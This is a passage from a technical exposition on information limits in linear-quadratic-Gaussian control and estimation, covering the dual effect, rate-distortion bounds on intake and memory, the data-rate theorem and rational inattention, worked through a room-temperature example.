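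Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries (2021), in *On Epistemics in Expected Free Energy for Linear Gaussian State Space Models*, proved that information gain does not affect the choice of action in linear Gaussian models. For one quantity and one sensor, the information gain is ½ ln(1 + P/r) nats, where P is the variance of the estimate before the reading and r is the variance of the sensor's noise. An action that adds a known amount to the state changes neither P nor r, so in the office every setting of the unit yields the same ½ ln 2 = 0.35 nats, or half a bit. In their two-dimensional test, an action that moved the state by one unit in each direction and one that moved it by ten both had an information gain of 1.386 nats.

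They then let the action select the transition matrix, as if the occupant could change a by opening a window. The information gain now depended on the action, rising from 0.70 nats for a multiplier of 0.1 to 9.21 nats for a multiplier of 100. The large multiplier gives a larger gain because it amplifies the agent's existing uncertainty, which leaves more for the reading to remove. But the variance left after the reading is 0.50 in each direction with the small multiplier and almost 1 with the large one, so the agent that gains the most information ends up less certain of its state.

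Even this drive disappears when the agent minimises the whole of expected free energy. Parts of the two motives cancel, leaving the mismatch between expected and preferred observations, plus a constant that depends only on sensor noise. In one test, the agent could double its position and fall short of its goal, or triple it and reach the goal exactly. Doubling scored better because tripling also spread out the predicted observations, so the preference reflected caution rather than a drive to learn more.

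Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, argues that this result is the absence of the dual effect, rediscovered under different terminology. The argument is convincing for actions that simply add to the state, but it does not cover actions that switch the dynamics. Those actions do change the variance, and the agent ignores this effect only because of how expected free energy combines its terms.

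An LQG model with known constants therefore cannot explain why a person or an animal looks around, tests a switch or tries something unfamiliar. If a simulated LQG agent explores, its designer must have added randomness or another motive. A bonus for information about the state would not make the agent explore, because every ordinary action earns the same bonus. A task of this kind also cannot show that people lack curiosity, because someone who understands the task gains nothing by exploring.

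### What makes exploration worthwhile

Lecture notes from Polytechnique Montréal point out that in most control problems, the agent may have to accept higher costs for a while to move the state to where it is easier to estimate. Fairly small changes to the LQG model are enough to create this trade-off.

An agent's action can affect how much it learns when a parameter is unknown. In *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026) study a sensor that shows y = θu + noise, where u is the action, θ is an unknown constant and the noise has variance 1. If θ has variance P before the reading, it has variance P/(1 + Pu²) afterwards. Starting from P = 1, an action of 0 leaves the variance unchanged, an action of 1 halves it and an action of 3 cuts it to a tenth. An occupant who did not know how much one notch adds would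 be in a similar position, and might do well to run the unit harder than comfort requires to find out.

Wang and colleagues show that, even with such a dual effect, the certainty-equivalent action is still best at a given step if the expected future cost does not depend on the action. Suppose the future cost is m² + P, where m is the current estimate of θ. A reading lowers P but also moves m, and on average m² rises by exactly as much as P falls. Only solutions of the heat equation have this property, and they are a narrow class. In general, even this one-parameter problem has no closed-form solution.

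Another change gives the agent some control over its sensor. In the model of Maynard-Zhang and colleagues, the sensor shows the state multiplied by the action, plus noise, as if the thermometer worked only when the unit was running and gave clearer readings the harder it ran. A certainty-equivalent occupant who believes the room is close to 20 degrees barely uses the unit, so the readings are almost pure noise and the belief hardly changes, even if it is wrong. *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations* (Sattar, Choi and colleagues, 2025) shows that in some such settings the standard LQG controller is a local maximum of the cost, so any small change to it would lower the cost.

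How much this matters depends on how informative the agent's ordinary actions are. Maynard-Zhang and colleagues measure this by a²L²S²/r, where S is the variance of the state when the agent does nothing. In the running example this value is 0.49, which by their thresholds for this system is in the range, from 0.22 to 0.89, where certainty equivalence fails badly. The certainty-equivalent occupant saves only a limited total amount compared with a plan that ignores all readings, however long the problem lasts, while an occupant who probes can save an amount that grows in proportion to time. If the value is below 0.08, no policy can save more than a limited amount, and if it is above 3.4, ordinary actions are informative enough for certainty equivalence to keep saving. The probing occupant adds a fixed push to the usual action when the estimate is near zero, the uncertainty is near its maximum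 and there has been no recent probe.

The noise can also depend on the state or the action. In Corva's example the noise variance is 1 + x², so the sensor is most accurate near zero, much as a sign is easier to read from close up. With a = b = q = 1 and a starting variance of 1, an agent that stays at zero expects to gain 0.55 nats from its next reading, while one that moves to 2 expects 0.17. Corva's proof applies to an agent that uses a Gaussian approximation, with the noise evaluated at the predicted state. It leaves open whether the exact, non-Gaussian uncertainty has a dual effect in the strict sense. If the noise depended directly on a known action, for instance because the unit's draught disturbed the thermometer, the filter would remain exact, and the occupant would have a reason to turn the unit down before an important reading.

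## A limit on how much information comes in at each step

So far the thermometer's noise has been fixed. Now suppose that a sensor in the room measures the temperature exactly, but the occupant can take in only a few bits about it each hour (an intake limit) and may choose which bits. The best choice is equivalent to reading an ordinary noisy thermometer whose noise the occupant has picked.

### One quantity and a few bits

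Suppose the room's deviation x is Gaussian with variance S, and the occupant receives a signal z about it, which could be a number, a word or a coloured light. The signal can carry at most B bits of information about x, so I(x; z) ≤ B. The mean squared error D of the occupant's estimate is then at least S · 2^(−2B).

The proof relies on the fact that the Gaussian has the largest entropy of all distributions with a given variance S. Let g be the Gaussian density and f any other density with the same mean and variance. Because log g is quadratic, its average depends only on the mean and variance, so it is the same under f as under g. The average of −log g under g is the Gaussian's entropy, ½ log₂(2πeS). The average of −log g under f is at least the entropy of f, because the average of log(f/g) under f is never negative. The entropy of f therefore cannot exceed the Gaussian's.

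Now let x̂ be the best estimate the occupant can make from z, and let h stand for the entropy of a continuous quantity. Subtracting x̂ shifts the distribution of x without changing its width, and ignoring z can only add uncertainty, so

h(x | z) = h(x − x̂ | z) ≤ h(x − x̂) ≤ ½ log₂(2πeD)

The last step applies the entropy fact to the error x − x̂, whose variance is D. The information in the signal is h(x) − h(x | z), which gives

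B ≥ ½ log₂(2πeS) − ½ log₂(2πeD) = ½ log₂(S/D)

and therefore D ≥ S · 2^(−2B).

A linear rule with Gaussian noise reaches this bound. If the signal is x plus independent Gaussian noise of variance S/(2^(2B) − 1), combining it with the prediction leaves a variance of exactly S · 2^(−2B). For the office with the unit off, S is 1.89, so a one-bit signal has a noise variance of 0.63 and leaves an error variance of 0.47.

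A literal one-bit message does worse. A light that shows only whether the room is above or below 20 degrees leaves 36% of the variance, or 0.69. A Gaussian signal would need only about 0.73 bits to leave the same variance.

### Several quantities at once

An occupant who cares about several independent quantities has to share out the bits. A quantity with variance Sᵢ costs ½ log₂(Sᵢ/Dᵢ) bits, and a small extra amount of information reduces its error in proportion to Dᵢ, the error that is left. The next fraction of a bit therefore does the most good where the remaining error is largest. The best agent spends everything on the quantity with the largest variance until its error has fallen to the level of the second largest, then spends equally on both, and so on. Every quantity that receives any bits ends up with the same error θ, and the others keep their full variance:

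Dᵢ = min(θ, Sᵢ)

Engineers call this rule *reverse water-filling* and θ the water level. Suppose that a corner office has a variance of 4 and an inner office a variance of 1:

| Bits in total | Error, corner office | Error, inner office | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Dividing a single bit equally between the offices would leave errors of 2 and 0.5, or 2.5 in total. When the limit is one bit or less, the best agent ignores the inner office. Someone watching it might conclude that it does not care about that office, although both errors count equally in its loss.

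When the quantities are correlated, the agent applies the rule to independent combinations of them. For example, heat leaking between two offices might give each temperature a variance of 2.5 and the pair a covariance of 1.5. The sum and difference of the temperatures, each divided by √2, are then independent, with variances of 4 and 1. An agent with one bit should take a noisy reading of the average temperature and learn nothing about the difference.

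### Tracking with a fixed number of bits per hour

When the temperature keeps changing, old information loses value. Let D be the error variance after the occupant has taken in R bits. An hour later it has become a²D + q, and the next R bits multiply it by 2^(−2R). The settled value satisfies D = 2^(−2R)(a²D + q), so

D = q / (2^(2R) − a²)

Luo and Young, in *Signal Extraction and Rational Inattention*, derive the same formula in nats. Solving it for R gives the *sequential rate-distortion function*, the fewest bits per step that keep the average error at D when each estimate is due before the next state arrives:

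R(D) = ½ log₂(a² + q/D)

Kostina and Hassibi (2016), in *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control*, also use entropy to explain why no nonlinear scheme can beat this. Adding an independent disturbance to a leftover error of given entropy creates the least new entropy when both are Gaussian, so an agent gains nothing by leaving itself a non-Gaussian uncertainty. Saving bits for later does not help either, because R(D) is convex in D, so an agent with a limit on its average number of bits per hour does best to use the same number every hour.

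To find the cost of control, put D into the formula for the price of noisy sight, which was 0.507 times the error variance on top of 0.93:

| Bits per hour | Kalman gain | Error variance | Control cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.89 | 1.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0 | 0.93 |

One bit an hour gives 89% of the benefit of perfect observation. The row for half a bit matches the result for the ordinary thermometer, so a Gaussian thermometer wastes none of the information it provides.

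The agent needs more information because it has to answer at once. If the occupant only wanted an accurate record of the temperature and could wait to see the whole series before describing it, an error of 0.20 would take about 0.87 bits per hour instead of 1, because later temperatures also carry information about earlier ones.

Suppose the sensor is the noisy thermometer, connected to the heating unit by a link that carries one bit an hour. Kostina and Hassibi show that the sensor should then run its own Kalman filter and send a compressed version of the change in its estimate. The thermometer's error of 0.5 is unavoidable, and the link adds 0.5/(4 − 0.64) = 0.15, for a total error of 0.65 and a control cost of 1.26.

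The occupant who takes in one bit an hour holds about 1.6 bits of information about the current temperature, because some of the earlier bits are still useful. A limit on memory therefore leads to a different formula from a limit on incoming information.

### The least information that keeps an unstable system in check

Suppose the central plant is wired backwards, so that every deviation doubles each hour (a = 2). Without new information, the variance of the occupant's error quadruples each hour, and the new disturbance adds q. One bit per hour cuts the total to a quarter, which cancels the quadrupling but leaves a quarter of the new disturbance, so the variance grows by q/4 = 0.17 every hour without limit. With 1.5 bits it settles at 0.17, and with 1.1 bits at 1.14. The steady-state variance, q/(2^(2R) − 4), is finite and positive only when R is more than 1.

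This is the scalar case of the *data-rate theorem*. For a system with many components, the intake must exceed

Σ log₂|λᵢ|

where the sum runs over the eigenvalues λᵢ of A with magnitude at least 1. These are the growth factors of the components that do not die away. A system with factors of 2, 1.2 and 0.3 needs more than 1 + 0.26 = 1.26 bits per step, and the third component needs none. Noisier disturbances raise the error in proportion, but the threshold depends only on the dynamics.

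Kostina and Hassibi trace how the theorem developed. The earliest versions assumed bounded disturbances and dealt with whether the system could be kept within fixed limits. Tatikonda and Mitter extended them to vectors, and Nair and Evans proved that the same threshold applies to the mean squared deviation when disturbances are unbounded. Tatikonda, Sahai and Mitter then connected the LQG cost to the sequential rate-distortion function, which made it possible to study how well a system performs above the threshold as well as whether it can be kept stable.

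When the noise is unbounded, how the agent uses its bits also matters. Suppose that each hour the occupant receives one of eight messages, each standing for a fixed range of temperatures. Eventually a disturbance will push the backwards-wired room so far from the target that the messages are too imprecise to bring it back. Engineers therefore widen the ranges when the room is far from the target and narrow them when it is close, which they call zooming out and in.

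### Choosing what to measure

With several components, reverse water-filling does not solve the tracking problem if the agent applies it afresh at every step. Suppose one quantity is redrawn at random every hour (a = 0) and another follows a random walk (a = 1), each with new disturbances of variance 1, and the agent can take in one bit an hour. Water-filling each hour leaves an error of 0.64 on each quantity, or 1.28 in total. With the same one bit, the agent could instead leave 0.75 on the first quantity and 0.5 on the random walk, for a total of 1.25. Knowing the random walk more precisely reduces the total error because that knowledge is still useful an hour later. Tatikonda and colleagues had proposed applying water-filling at each step. Kostina and Hassibi note that this fails because the variances at the start of each step depend on how the agent allocated its earlier bits.

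Tanaka, Mohajerin Esfahani and Mitter (2015), in *LQG Control with Minimum Directed Information*, solved the general problem of finding the agent that takes in the least information while keeping the LQG cost below a target J. Their measure is *directed information*, which adds up what each action reveals about the states so far beyond what earlier actions revealed. The mutual information between the full sequences of states and actions would be too large, because it also counts the effect of actions on later states, which is not information the agent has to take in.

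The best agent has three parts:

- a sensor that reports chosen linear combinations of the state plus Gaussian noise, y = Cx + v
- a Kalman filter that estimates the state from those reports
- the usual certainty-equivalent controller, u = −Lx̂

The sensor can be a physical device or a calculation that discards detail from exact data, which is why Tanaka and colleagues call it a virtual sensor.

The design starts with the control problem. Solving its Riccati equation gives L, Γ and the error weights Θ = Lᵀ(N + BᵀΓB)L. The designer then chooses the covariance Σ that should remain after each reading, so as to minimise

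½ log₂ det(AΣAᵀ + Q) − ½ log₂ det Σ

subject to tr(ΘΣ) + tr(ΓQ) ≤ J and Σ ≤ AΣAᵀ + Q. The expression to be minimised is the information taken in per step. The first condition keeps the cost below the target, and the second prevents the agent from becoming less certain in any direction by looking. In the office, this reduces to minimising ½ log₂((0.64D + 0.68)/D) with 0.507D + 0.93 ≤ J. For larger systems, a change of variables turns it into a *semidefinite program*, a type of convex optimisation over matrices that standard software can solve. Last, the designer works out which sensor would produce that Σ, using CᵀV⁻¹C = Σ⁻¹ − P⁻¹, where V is the covariance of the sensor's noise and P = AΣAᵀ + Q.

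The proof that no other policy does better starts from an arbitrary policy, which may be nonlinear and random. Tanaka and colleagues replace it with a linear Gaussian policy that produces the same variances and covariances. The quadratic cost depends only on these, so it stays the same, and the information does not increase because the disturbances are Gaussian. They then rewrite the linear policy as a noisy sensor followed by a linear function of its measurements so far, and the separation principle gives the filter and the controller. This settled a question left open by *SDP-based Joint Sensor and Controller Design for Information-regularized Optimal LQG Control* (Tanaka and Sandberg, 2015), which had solved a version with a penalty per bit, but only among linear sensors.

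Tanaka and colleagues tried the method on a random unstable system with four components:

| Cost target | Bits per step | Numbers reported by the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | 6.13 | 3 |
| 40 | 3.27 | 2 |
| 80 | 1.60 | 1 |

Raising the acceptable cost by about a fifth, from 33 to 40, nearly halves the information needed. As the acceptable cost rises, the sensor also stops reporting some directions of the state entirely, just as the agent with one bit ignored the inner office. However high the acceptable cost, the system needs at least 1.17 bits per step to remain stable.

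*Reducing the LQG Cost with Minimal Communication* (Sabag, Tian and colleagues, 2021) adds a noisy reading that doesn't count toward the controller's information limit. The best extra signal is again a linear reading of the current state with Gaussian noise, and the sender gains nothing from knowing what the controller has already seen. In the office, an occupant with the ordinary thermometer and an extra half bit an hour would have an error of 0.23. Reaching that accuracy without the thermometer would take 0.93 bits an hour.

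### Rational inattention

Economists call this limit *rational inattention*. In *Implications of rational inattention*, Sims (2003) proposed that what people observe can affect their actions only through a channel of finite capacity. Prices and spending react slowly to news, which economists usually explain by assuming that change is costly. Sims showed that a limited channel can also slow these reactions, because a person who takes in little information finds out late. In *Rational inattention and monetary economics*, Sims presents the idea as a possible single explanation for several kinds of delay in the economy.

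Suppose the occupant can take in half a bit of information an hour, and an open door warms the room by one degree. The true deviation in that hour and the next two is 1, 0.8 and 0.64 degrees. On average, the occupant's estimate in those hours is 0.50, 0.60 and 0.56 degrees. The estimate peaks an hour late, at 60% of the original change.

An occupant with the ordinary noisy thermometer would react in exactly the same way. Luo and Young point out that the two theories come apart when the environment changes. Suppose that the variance of the disturbances doubles to 1.36. The outcome then depends on what stays fixed:

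| | Gain | Error variance | Bits per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After, same thermometer | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| After, same cap on bits | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| After, same price per bit | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.79 |

With a fixed thermometer, the gain rises, as it always does when only the process noise grows. With a fixed cap, the gain stays at 0.5 because it equals 1 − 2^(−2R), which depends only on the number of bits. The noise in the occupant's perception doubles along with the disturbances. In the last row, each bit carries a constant penalty, set so that half a bit was the best amount before the change. The losses here are for tracking alone and leave out that penalty. After the change, the occupant takes in more information, and the error rises only a little.

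So an economist who measures people's perceptual noise in calm times and treats it as fixed could mispredict their behaviour in turbulent times. By the same reasoning, a central bank can influence how much attention firms give to the economy, and Luo and Young cite work in which this changes the best monetary policy. But in the one-variable case, economists cannot tell from data on a single stable period whether people have limited capacity or just poor instruments, because every level of capacity has a matching level of noise.

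Sims's method worked for a single state variable. With several, the person must also choose what to attend to. This is the sensor problem again, and economists now also solve it by semidefinite programming. *Linear quadratic approximation of rationally inattentive control problems* (Miao and Zhang, 2023) extends the method to nonlinear economic models by approximating them with LQG models. In one application, limited attention combined with variable use of machinery makes investment, consumption and working hours move together after several kinds of shock, a pattern that economists have found hard to explain. The approximation assumes that uncertainty is Gaussian, and Sims (2005) warned in *Rational Inattention* that economists had often assumed this where it was not optimal.

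### From information to actual bits

Mutual information is a lower limit on the number of bits a wire must carry, and real codes need somewhat more. The ideal scheme adds Gaussian noise to the state, but a digital device has to round, and rounding errors are spread evenly over an interval. Kostina and Hassibi recount that at high precision, rounding takes about 0.25 extra bits per number. At low precision, engineers can add a random number known to both ends before rounding and subtract it afterwards, which makes the error independent of the signal. Rounding with this *dither* takes at most about 0.75 extra bits at any precision. A message must also have a whole number of bits, which can add as much as one more bit on average.

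For LQG control, the average message length needed therefore lies between the minimum directed information and that minimum plus one bit, plus about 0.75 bits for every number the sensor reports. Keeping the office's cost at 1.03 takes between 1 and 2.75 bits an hour. This range is wide, but the upper end is a worst-case guarantee. In a test with a = 2 and disturbances from the Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than the Gaussian, Kostina and Hassibi's simple code stayed within about 0.72 bits of the lower bound. It did not use dither and sent only the rounded difference between the controller's prediction and the true state.

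These codes use short messages for common surprises and long ones for rare surprises. Kostina and Hassibi left open whether a link that sends the same number of bits every hour could get as close. The gap disappears for a single Gaussian quantity if the link itself adds Gaussian noise, as some radio links do. The sender then only has to transmit the surprise at the right strength, without any code.

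Atay, Chandrasekaran and Kostina (2026), in *Rate-Cost Tradeoffs in Nonlinear Control*, extended the result to systems that are neither linear nor Gaussian. Let F be the minimum directed information per step that keeps the average cost below the target over n steps. They proved that the average number of bits a real link needs is at least F and at most

F + log₂(F + 3.4) + 2 + 1/n

In a nonlinear system, estimation and control can't always be designed separately, so the usual method of sending the controller a compressed state may not be optimal. In the construction by Atay and colleagues, the sensor's end instead computes the action and sends a code for it. The ideal policy chooses its actions partly at random, but they show that the two ends don't need a shared source of randomness. It is enough for the sender to choose privately between two fixed policies at the start. This choice adds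 at most one bit over the whole run, which gives the 1/n in the formula.

For the scalar office, the new bound is weaker than the old one. Even when F is close to zero, the new bound on the overhead is about 3.8 bits, compared with 1.75 for dithered rounding. The new bound is stronger for large systems because its logarithm grows slowly. With fifty independent components that each take in one bit per step, the overhead is at most 38.7 bits for dithered rounding, while the new bound is about 7.7 bits over a long run, or 0.15 per component. The new bound also recovers the data-rate threshold for linear systems.

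The theorem shows that a good code exists but does not provide a practical one, and for nonlinear systems F is hard to compute. Atay and colleagues calculated F for a linear system and for one in which the next state depends on the square of the current one. They used only four time steps and nine possible actions, because larger versions took too long to compute. Over the range of costs both systems could reach, the quadratic one needed more information for the same cost.

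## A limit on how much the agent can remember

An occupant with an intake limit remembers everything that has come in. Suppose instead that the occupant can take in thermometer readings without limit but can keep at most B bits about all the readings so far. Wen and colleagues solve this problem for an agent that only predicts, so the heating unit stays off. The occupant updates the agent state S(t) step by step and bases each estimate on it alone, and I(S(t); H(t)) ≤ B must hold every hour.

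The step-by-step update makes the problem hard because any information the occupant drops now is also missing from every later estimate. Wen and colleagues first solve the easier problem without the step-by-step requirement, then show when a step-by-step agent can do equally well.

### The problem without step-by-step updates

Let x̂ be the Kalman estimate, which an agent with unlimited memory would report, and let m be the limited agent's estimate. In the easier problem, the occupant may reread the full record every hour and choose a new m, as long as m holds at most B bits about the record. Every step-by-step agent satisfies this condition because it computes m from its agent state, so m cannot contain more information about the record than that state does. The lowest error in the easier problem is therefore a lower bound on the error of every step-by-step agent.

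Each hour is now a separate problem, and the expected squared error splits in the same way as for the Kalman filter:

E[(x − m)²] = Σ + E[(x̂ − m)²]

The first part is the posterior variance, 0.5 in the running example, which no memory can reduce. The second part is the error from describing x̂ with B bits. Since x̂ is Gaussian, this is the rate-distortion problem from the previous section, applied to the estimate instead of the temperature. The variance of x̂ is V = S − Σ = 1.89 − 0.5 = 1.39, so the lowest possible error is

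Σ + 2^(−2B) V = 0.5 + 2^(−2B) × 1.39

This comes to 1.89 with no memory, 0.85 with one bit and 0.59 with two. The occupant reaches it with

m = F x̂ + ε, where F = 1 − 2^(−2B)

and ε is independent Gaussian noise of variance Ψ = F(1 − F)V. With one bit, F is 0.75 and Ψ is 0.26. (Wen and colleagues write these formulas with natural exponentials, so their B is in nats.)

### Putting the updates back

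The Kalman filter itself works step by step. In the running example it is

x̂(t+1) = 0.4 x̂(t) + 0.5 y(t+1)

where 0.4 is a(1 − K). The limited occupant no longer has x̂(t), only m(t), which is 0.75 x̂(t) plus noise. Suppose the occupant applies the same rule to m(t) and multiplies the reading's weight by 0.75:

0.4 m(t) + 0.375 y(t+1) = 0.75 x̂(t+1) + 0.4 ε(t)

The right-hand side has the form the easier problem asks for, except that it has too little noise. The old noise has shrunk to 0.4 of its size, so its variance is 0.16 × 0.26 = 0.04 instead of 0.26. The occupant makes up the difference by adding fresh noise of variance 0.22:

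m(t+1) = 0.4 m(t) + 0.375 y(t+1) + fresh noise

This agent updates step by step, holds exactly one bit about the record and has an error of 0.85, so no agent with a one-bit cap can do better. The argument works because the easier problem fixes the amount of noise in each hour's estimate but not how the noises in different hours are related, so the occupant can reuse what is left of the old noise.

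The occupant can add noise but cannot remove it, so the argument requires that the old noise left after each update not exceed the permitted amount. For a single quantity this always holds, even in the first few hours, before the filter has settled. From one hour to the next, the variance of the Kalman estimate is multiplied by a², and the new surprise then adds to it, so it ends up at least a² times as large as before. The variance of the old noise is multiplied by a²(1 − K)², which is smaller than a². Since the permitted noise is proportional to the variance of the estimate, the remaining old noise never exceeds it.

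| Bits kept | Weight on old estimate | Weight on reading | Variance of fresh noise | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 1.19 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.375 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.59 |
| Unlimited | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |

The weight on the old estimate is 0.4 in every row. The step size is one minus this weight, so it is always 0.6. This matches the result of Kumar and colleagues that the best step size does not depend on the cap.

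With the five readings from the earlier example and some invented noise, the one-bit agent does this:

| Hour | Reading | Fresh noise | One-bit estimate | Unlimited estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.2 | −0.5 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 1.37 | 1.90 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.34 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0.71 | 0.90 |

### Why the agent adds noise

The best agent adds noise to its memory because m would otherwise be an exact function of the readings and would break any finite cap. Storing a smaller number would not help, since the occupant could always multiply it back up. Gaussian noise meets the cap with the least squared error. It makes 1.0 and 1.1 degrees almost indistinguishable but still separates 1 from 4. The factor of 0.75 allows for the noise by pulling the remembered estimate towards 20 degrees, as the Kalman filter does with an unreliable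 reading.

Kumar and colleagues treat the noise as a simple model of rounding. A computer cannot store the exact number it calculates, and the rounding error behaves roughly like a small random number. They measure memory by mutual information rather than by the entropy of the agent state because entropy would also count the infinitely many random decimals of the Gaussian noise, which contain no information about the room.

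The best step size depends on whether the cap or the noise stays fixed. Kumar and colleagues find that if the noise has a fixed size, the best step size rises with it, because a larger step makes the stored number vary more relative to the noise and clears out old noise sooner. Under a fixed cap, a larger step also brings more noise, which cancels the advantage. They tested a standard algorithm that adjusts its own step size as data come in. Even with the noise fixed at the level that suits the best step size, the algorithm settled on a different step size, because it did not account for the noise changing with the step. Adding a term for that change fixed the problem.

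### Remembering one bit and taking in one bit

With a perfect thermometer, an occupant who takes in one bit an hour has an error of 0.20, while one who can hold only one bit in total, old or new, has an error of 0.47. The first occupant's error is smaller because they also keep some information from earlier hours, and so hold about 1.6 bits.

With the ordinary thermometer, the intake limit is a link that carries the thermometer's filtered estimate to the occupant at R bits an hour.

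| Bits | Error with an intake limit | Error with a memory limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.89 | 1.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For an error D, the bits needed are:

Intake: R = ½ log₂(a² + V(1 − a²)/(D − Σ))

Memory: B = ½ log₂(V/(D − Σ))

*The CEO problem with inter-block memory* (2019) studies an estimator that receives compressed reports from several noisy observers, and includes a formula equivalent to the one for intake. Each hour's surprise adds variance V(1 − a²) to the Kalman estimate. The intake formula covers only this new part, while the memory formula covers the whole estimate.

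The difference is greatest for quantities that change slowly. Take two quantities with q = r = 1, a slow one with a = 0.99 and a faster one with a = 0.9. To get within 0.1 of the lowest possible error, an agent has to take in 1.72 bits per step for the slow one and 1.64 for the fast one. It has to hold 4.5 bits for the slow one and 2.8 for the fast one, because the slow quantity wanders much further from its average. If a were 1, the quantity's variance would grow without limit, and so would the error of an agent with any fixed memory cap. With a = 1, q = 0.68, a perfect sensor and a known starting point, an agent with one bit of memory would have an error variance of 17 after 100 steps and 170 after 1,000. An agent that took in one bit per step would stay at 0.23 or below. Wen and colleagues therefore assume a stable system when they calculate long-run losses.

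The two limits also make agents react differently to news. Suppose again that an open door warms the room by one degree and that the thermometer is perfect. The true deviation over three hours is 1, 0.8 and 0.64 degrees. An occupant who can take in one bit an hour estimates 0.75, 0.75 and 0.63 on average, nearly matching the true deviation by the third hour. An occupant who can remember only one bit estimates 0.75, 0.60 and 0.48, which is a quarter too low each hour but has no lag.

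The memory cap also covers the newest reading, since the estimate may depend only on the agent state. With the ordinary thermometer, the occupant who keeps one bit has an error of 0.85, while someone who uses each hour's reading in full and then forgets it has an error of 0.65. Under Wen and colleagues' definition, this person needs unlimited capacity, because the agent state briefly contains an exact reading. Kumar and colleagues also include the current input in the agent state. The cap is a reasonable description of an agent that must fit everything it knows into a small working state before it acts, but a poor description of one that can look at its latest input in full and is short only of room for the past.

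The one-bit cap applies to information about the thermometer's readings, and each reading is partly error. An occupant who holds one bit about the readings therefore holds only 0.58 bits about the temperature.

### Dividing memory among many quantities

When the agent tracks several independent quantities, each has its own Vᵢ, and the best agent divides B among them to minimise the sum of 2^(−2Bᵢ)Vᵢ. The solution is again reverse water-filling, applied to the variances of the Kalman estimates. If some quantities matter more than others, the designer multiplies each quantity by the square root of its weight in the loss and then uses the same rule.

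Wen and colleagues work this out for 300 quantities in three groups of 100. In their first test q = r = 1 throughout, and the groups differ only in how quickly their quantities return to the average, with a = 0.99, 0.95 and 0.9. The corresponding values of V are 49.6, 9.6 and 4.7. The best division is:

| Total bits | a = 0.99 | a = 0.95 | a = 0.9 | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6,577 |
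| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 2,854 |
| 200 | 159 | 41 | 0 | 1,743 |
| 500 | 263 | 145 | 92 | 571 |
| 1,000 | 430 | 311 | 259 | 221 |
| Unlimited | | | | 182 |

The first 118 or so bits of memory all go to the slowest group. Each extra bit is then split equally between the slowest and middle groups up to about 223 bits, and equally among all three groups after that. Dividing the first 100 bits equally among the groups would leave a total error of 4,211 instead of 2,854.

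The agent should use its memory mainly for the quantities that change slowly, even though notes about the fast ones go out of date sooner. Fast quantities stay close to their average, so an agent that ignores them loses little. With no memory, the agent's average error per quantity is 5.3 for the fast group and 50 for the slow group.

In the second test, all quantities have a = 0.95 and r = 1, and the process noise variance is 10, 3 or 1. The group with the largest variance gets all the memory until the total reaches about 88 bits, and the group with the smallest gets none until the total reaches about 252 bits.

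The third test varies the quality of the observations. All quantities have a = 0.95 and q = 1, so they behave identically, but the observation noise has an effective variance of 0.1 for one group, 10 for another and 160 for the last. The first 19 bits of memory all go to the best-observed group, and the worst-observed group gets none until the total reaches about 145 bits. The agent gains more from remembering accurate observations, since very noisy ones do little to improve its estimates. Adding memory is therefore largely pointless when the sensors are poor. Even with unlimited memory, the error on each quantity in the worst-observed group is 7.0, compared with 10.3 for an agent that ignores that group.

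### Coupled quantities

For a system with several components, Wen and colleagues' proof works if two conditions hold. Both involve the matrix G = (I − KC)A, which multiplies the old Kalman estimate in the formula for the new one. G corresponds to the 0.4 above.

Suppose first that the cap is large enough for every direction of the estimate to receive some capacity. Let D be the covariance of the noise in the agent's memory, measured in the units of the estimate itself. The condition is then

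G D Gᵀ ≤ D

so that, after an update, the old noise is no larger in any direction than the permitted noise.

With a smaller cap, water-filling leaves some directions out of memory entirely, and the agent must then be able to update the directions it kept without knowing the ones it dropped. Both conditions always hold when all four matrices of the model (A, C and the two noise covariances) are diagonal, as in the three tests so far, because no quantity affects any other.

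They can fail when quantities interact. The last test has 100 pairs of quantities and 100 single ones, all with a = 0.95 and q = r = 1. In each pair, 5% of the second quantity leaks into the first at every step. Under water-filling, an agent with a small memory would keep one number per pair, a weighted sum in which the first quantity counts about 1.6 times as much as the second. To update this sum exactly, the agent also needs a little of the other combination, which it did not keep. A linear agent of this kind then cannot achieve the solution to the easier problem, and the best step-by-step agent is unknown. In this system, the problem affects all caps below about 99 bits.

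Below 99 bits, the formula still gives a lower bound on the error. The agent probably comes close to that bound here, because the update gives the missing combination a weight of only 0.012, compared with 0.38 for the combination the agent kept. The gap could be larger with stronger coupling. Wen and colleagues leave open whether their conditions are necessary, so some systems that don't meet them might still reach the bound.

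The solution is known when the cap is above 99 bits. Each pair then receives more than twice as much capacity as a single quantity. The ratio is 2.6 at 99 bits and gets closer to 2 as the cap grows. The leak makes the first quantity in each pair vary more, so the agent needs more memory for it. It also makes the two quantities move together, so the agent can save memory by remembering what they have in common.

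### Average information and actual storage

*Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (2023) describes an agent with a hard memory limit as a finite-state machine. The machine has a fixed number of memory states, a rule that maps the current state and the new observation to the next state, and a rule that maps each state to an output. An agent with B bits of memory has 2^B states.

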